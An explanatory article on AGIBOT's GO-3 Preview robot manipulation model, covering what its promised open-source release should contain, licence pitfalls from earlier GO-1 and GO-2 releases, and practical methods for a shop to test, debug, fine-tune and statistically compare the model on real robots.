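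An agentic manipulation policy makes more sense when the jobs keep changing, the objects are solid and a few minutes' delay is acceptable, as when sorting a mixed box of returned goods overnight. Nobody has to record demonstrations for each new object, and the agent can work around an awkward grasp. Given the damage in Zhang and colleagues' trials, the robot should work behind a barrier with strict limits on force and speed.

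Shops need both kinds of ability. Most orders repeat, so a specialist can learn to fetch the popular drinks quickly, while a general-purpose model interprets unusual requests and steps in when a grasp fails. GO-3 Preview with Genie Master is designed for this work, but a shop could also pair a similar planner with another specialist, such as π0.5. GO-3 makes sense if it completes the shop's routine tasks more often, or with less help from the planner, than the alternatives.

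## What the open release must contain and how to test the model

A shop can't find out whether GO-3 Preview suits its work until AGIBOT releases the model and the shop runs it on its own shelves. 路 reports that Yao Maoqing said the company planned to fully open-source both GO-3 Preview and Genie Master by the end of 2026. AGIBOT does not appear to have released any weights, code or licence for GO-3 Preview by early December. The places to look are AgibotTech on GitHub and agibot-world on Hugging Face, where AGIBOT published its earlier releases.

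Reports differ on what else is coming. 东方财富网 mentions only GO-3 Preview. 摩根商研所 (2026), in a DoNews column of 20 November titled *智元想做具身智能的“安卓”，但安卓的赚钱逻辑不在系统里*, adds Lingqu OS 1.0, an operating system for robots, and still describes all three releases as plans. According to the column, AGIBOT also expects to open up about 200 million lines of code with the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source body. Most of that is probably operating system code and software packages, so the figure doesn't show that GO-3's release will be complete.

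Genie Evolver, the post-training system, is on none of these lists, possibly because AGIBOT will need something to sell. Google gives Android away and earns money from closed services that run on it, and 摩根商研所 names post-training as one thing AGIBOT could sell. The column also argues that AGIBOT gains from a wide release because robots running GO-3 at other companies would send back data from real work. A shop should check whether the released software uploads recordings to AGIBOT and whether the shop can turn this off.

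### What "fully open-source" can cover

Anyone who has the source code for ordinary software can rebuild and change it. A trained model has more parts, and a company can call it open after publishing only some of them.

| Part | What a user can do with it | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on their own computers and keep one version for as long as they like | Any use except through a service that the supplier can change or close |
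| Inference code, with settings | Turn images and joint positions into the right commands | Running the weights without a lot of guesswork |
| Fine-tuning code | Adapt the model to a new robot or task | Adapting it without first writing a training program |
| Pre-training code and data | See what the model learned from, and repeat the scaling experiments | Checking whether a "zero-shot" task was really new |
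| Simulator and test set-up | Repeat the benchmark results | Checking the rankings |
| Licence | Use all of this legally, perhaps in a business | Putting the model to work with any legal certainty |

A shop needs the weights, the inference and fine-tuning code, and a licence that allows commercial use. It could never afford to repeat the pre-training, but a list of the tasks in the training data would still help outsiders judge how new the 100 tasks in AGIBOT's scaling experiments were.

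AGIBOT might also release the parts at different times. amap-cvlab's *ABot-Manipulation* (2026) shows that another robot model, ABot-M0, was released in stages, with the technical report on 11 February, the weights and inference code on 27 February, and the training code and data on 27 March. If AGIBOT did the same, it could publish the weights on 31 December and say it had kept its promise, but customers would still have to wait for the tools to adapt the model.

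### AGIBOT's earlier releases

GO-1's release is the closest precedent. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* presented the model on 10 March 2025, and the weights followed 193 days later. The project's GitHub page, AgiBot World, lists two versions of the model, one of which is lighter and has no latent planner. The page also has code for running and fine-tuning them, but lists no pre-training script. It includes examples for two simulators and a real robot. The training data was already public, and its 43.8 terabytes take about four days to download at a gigabit per second.

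This release was generous to researchers but much less useful to companies, because the data and code are licensed under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The model's Hugging Face page, AgiBot-World's *GO-1*, gives the same licence for the weights. Users have to credit the source, share any adapted version on the same terms and keep to non-commercial purposes. A university can fine-tune GO-1 and publish the result, but a shop that wants it to restock shelves needs separate permission. GO-1 therefore doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's standard definition of open source, which excludes licences that bar business use, although its developers announced it as "open-sourced".

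AGIBOT has released less of GO-2. Eight months after the launch, it doesn't seem to have published the weights. In its summary of its April releases, AGIBOT calls the dataset open source but doesn't use the term for GO-2. The company did publish code for a research model that, like GO-2, plans in movements. *ACoT-VLA* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes that model. Outsiders can therefore study the main idea behind GO-2 but can't check the results AGIBOT reported for it. The same could happen with GO-3 if AGIBOT published code for WRAM without the weights behind the rankings.

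The company has been more open with its simulator. AGIBOT (2026) describes all of Genie Sim 3.0's assets, datasets and evaluation code as fully open source. The reinforcement learning phase of the AGIBOT WORLD 2026 data is for non-commercial use only, and AGIBOT named no licence in its announcement of the first phase, so a company should check the terms of each phase before training on it.

Given this record, GO-3 could easily come with a non-commercial licence too. But if AGIBOT wants data from other companies' workplaces, it has a good reason to allow commercial use, since few companies will build on a model they can't use in their business.

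### Checking the licence and the checkpoint

Testing should start with the licence, because a model can pass every other test and still be one the company may not use. Licence problems don't show up in the robot's behaviour, and they tend to be noticed only when a customer's lawyer asks about them, after the company has paid for the engineering. The code, weights and data can each have different terms, as can any model that GO-3 builds on. GO-1, for example, builds on a vision-language model called InternVL 2.5-2B. Terms can also change between versions. OpenGalaxea, which publishes the G0.5 policy, applies different licences to its files depending on the version's date. A tester should therefore save a copy of the licence with the exact files downloaded.

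Next, the tester has to check whether the released checkpoint (the file of trained weights) is the one that produced the ranked results. AGIBOT's RoboDojo entry was called GO-3 Nano Preview, and the company probably fine-tuned a separate version for each benchmark. OpenGalaxea publishes its base model alongside the versions tuned for particular tests and robots. AGIBOT could do the same and add a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.

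If AGIBOT releases only the base model, the tester has to fine-tune it before trying to match a ranking. A low result is then hard to interpret, because the tester's fine-tuning could have caused it.

The release also needs the files that go with the weights, including the normalization statistics. Policies usually work with rescaled joint positions, and these statistics are used to convert the results back into real angles. If the statistics come from another robot, the arm may move smoothly but to the wrong place.

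### Reproducing one benchmark result

RoboTwin is the best choice for a first check because it is quick to run, it doesn't need an agent, and the GO-1 release already included an example for it. However, it does little to show which top model is better. RoboDojo would be more informative, but repeating AGIBOT's result there would also require the agent that directed the model.

If AGIBOT reports a 93% success rate from 5,000 attempts, a tester who also makes 5,000 should get within about one percentage point of that 19 times out of 20. With 500 attempts, ten for each task, the margin is about 2.3 points, which is small enough to catch a serious mistake. A result of 85% would point to a real difference in the set-up, such as fine-tuning on clean scenes where AGIBOT used randomized ones. A result near zero nearly always means that the model and the simulator aren't connected properly.

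A common connection fault is using the wrong control frequency. AGIBOT's robots recorded GO-1's training data at 30 steps a second, but the LIBERO benchmark uses 10, so the developers changed the model's settings when they fine-tuned it for LIBERO. If a robot carries out commands meant for 30 steps a second at 10, it moves at a third of the intended speed and may run out of time. The opposite mistake makes it move at three times the intended speed, which is much safer to discover in a simulator than on a real robot.

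### The first run on a real robot

In its account of building GO-1, OpenDriveLab warns that engineers tend to blame the model when a robot fails. A wrong coordinate frame or a small hardware fault can reduce the success rate to zero, while a more accurate model only raises it by some percentage.

The first test on the robot should replay recorded movements without using the model. An operator steers the arm through a task, puts every object back in exactly the same place, and has the robot repeat the recorded movements. The GO-1 team did this with a screw on top of a water bottle. Differences in the robots' controllers and software caused grasping errors of 1 to 10 millimetres, and the gripper dropped the screw or held it off-centre. Even a good model will probably struggle if it learns from such recordings. A site with several robots should also replay each recording on a different robot,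 because otherwise it can't safely combine their data.

The model can then try a few tasks zero-shot, at low speed and with a person at the emergency stop. This is a fair test on a G2, since G2 robots recorded the AGIBOT WORLD 2026 data. On another robot, it mostly tests the connections between the model and the robot. GO-1 was pre-trained only on data from the G1 and could fold cloth on other kinds of robot, but only after fine-tuning on fewer than 200 folding demonstrations. A fair test of GO-3 on a different robot should therefore also come after fine-tuning.

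Arms with a different number of joints need special attention. The notes to an adapted *DreamZero* checkpoint on Hugging Face list a correction that makes six-joint arms fit a command format built around the seven joints of the AgiBot G1. If the fourth number in a command goes to the wrong joint, every number after it may too.

The table below combines faults that the GO-1 team met with others that follow from how policies send commands.

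| What the robot does | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| It misses the object even when replaying a recording | Controller, calibration or hardware | Replay the recording on a second robot |
| It moves smoothly to the wrong place | Wrong coordinate frame or normalization statistics | Command a known position and measure where the gripper ends up |
| One joint turns the wrong way | Joints in the wrong order | Move each joint separately |
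| Every movement is too fast or too slow | Wrong control frequency | Compare the setting with the rate of the recordings |
| It doesn't start moving | Idle frames at the start of the demonstrations | Cut them and fine-tune again |
| It repeats or skips a step | The scene looks the same before and after the step | Make finished work visible to the cameras |

The GO-1 team saw the last fault in a supermarket checkout task. After the robot scanned an item, its cameras showed the same view as before, so the policy couldn't tell which items it had already scanned. Moving scanned items to the other side of the counter might have fixed this.

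The tester should also time each update. AGIBOT hasn't said what computer GO-3 needs. GO-1 runs in about 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, and its developers provided a way to run it on a separate server, since the robot's own computer may be too weak. A server adds network delay, which usually makes the robot pause between groups of movements or close its gripper where the object used to be.

### Fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations

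A first set of 100 to 200 demonstrations is reasonable for one task, but the number of demonstrations is a poor measure of the amount of data. *ACoT-VLA* (Zhong, 2026) lists the data AGIBOT's researchers used for three tasks on the G1. The hours are calculated from the number of images, recorded at 30 per second.

| Task | Recordings | Average length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a stain | 177 | 67 seconds | 3.3 hours |
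| Pouring water | 1,821 | 93 seconds | 46.9 hours |
| Picking up varied objects | 1,936 | 4 seconds | 2.0 hours |

The picking task had eleven times as many recordings as the wiping task but less robot time, so a shop that budgets by the number of recordings could be wrong by a large factor. A better approach is to fine-tune on half the recordings, then on all of them, and collect more only if the second half clearly helped.

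The GO-1 team found that it helps when operators recording demonstrations take different routes to an object, because each route is a valid way to do the task. Differences in speed only make training harder, so operators in a small project can agree on a pace. The team also had a second person disturb the demonstrations by moving objects, changing the light or switching the instruction from a kiwi to an orange halfway through. The operator had to keep adapting, so each recording gave the model more to learn from.

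The engineers also have to decide how much of the model to train. For GO-1, training the whole model took about 70 gigabytes of graphics memory, while training only the action expert took about 24, which fits on a much cheaper card. The developers strongly recommend full training for the best performance, but training only the action expert is still useful for finding faults in the data before the engineers rent a larger machine.

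Before the fine-tuned model moves the robot, it should pass an open-loop test. The model receives images from the demonstrations, and a program compares its commands with what the operator did. If the two differ widely on recordings the model was trained on, the problem is probably in the data, the code that loads the data, or the training. A good match doesn't mean the robot will succeed, because in this test the model never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

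The shop should also fine-tune a rival such as π0.5 on the same demonstrations. Fine-tuning will improve almost any decent model, and the shop needs to know whether GO-3 improves more.

### Testing on new objects and layouts

The shop should choose its test objects and layouts before anyone records a demonstration, and keep them out of the training data. It helps to report results separately for familiar objects in new positions, new objects of a familiar kind, and new objects in a different part of the shop. A robot that does well only on the first has learned the task only for the current stock, and the shop will have to record more demonstrations whenever the stock changes.

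Small changes in test conditions can hide a real difference between models. The GO-1 team found that the same model could have quite different success rates in the morning and the afternoon because the light had changed or someone had nudged an object. In their example, 5% noise hides a 2% improvement. They therefore fixed the lighting and used rulers to put every strawberry, orange and carrot in the same spot for each trial. A shop can test varied layouts with the same precision by writing down, say, 100 of them and measuring out each one for every model. It should also alternate between the models, because if one runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon, no number of trials will separate the effect of the model from that of the light.

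### How many attempts separate 73% from 85%

Suppose GO-3 succeeds in 73% of attempts at a shop's tasks as released, close to AGIBOT's own zero-shot average, and in 85% after fine-tuning. By the formula used for RoboTwin, each version needs

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.842)^2 \times \frac{0.73 \times 0.27 + 0.85 \times 0.15}{(0.85 - 0.73)^2} \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.3246}{0.0144} \approx 177$$

attempts. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between two equally good models to 5%, and the 0.842 provides an 80% chance of finding a real one. Both versions together need 354 attempts. At three minutes each, including the time to reset the scene, that is about 18 hours of work.

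Many robot tests use far fewer attempts. With 50 attempts per version, the shop would detect the 12-point improvement only about one time in three. With 20 attempts per version, the worse version would match or beat the better one more than one time in five.

As on RoboTwin, testing both versions on the same layouts reduces the number of attempts needed. If both fail in the same 10% of layouts, only the original fails in another 17% and only the fine-tuned version fails in another 5%. About 118 layouts are then enough, or 236 attempts in total. The shop should choose the number of layouts in advance, because a tester who keeps checking the results and stops once they look convincing will find differences that aren't there.

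The attempts also need to cover many objects. If the model puts the same bottle on the counter in 150 of 177 attempts, the shop has an accurate success rate for that bottle but still doesn't know how well the model handles the other products on the shelf.
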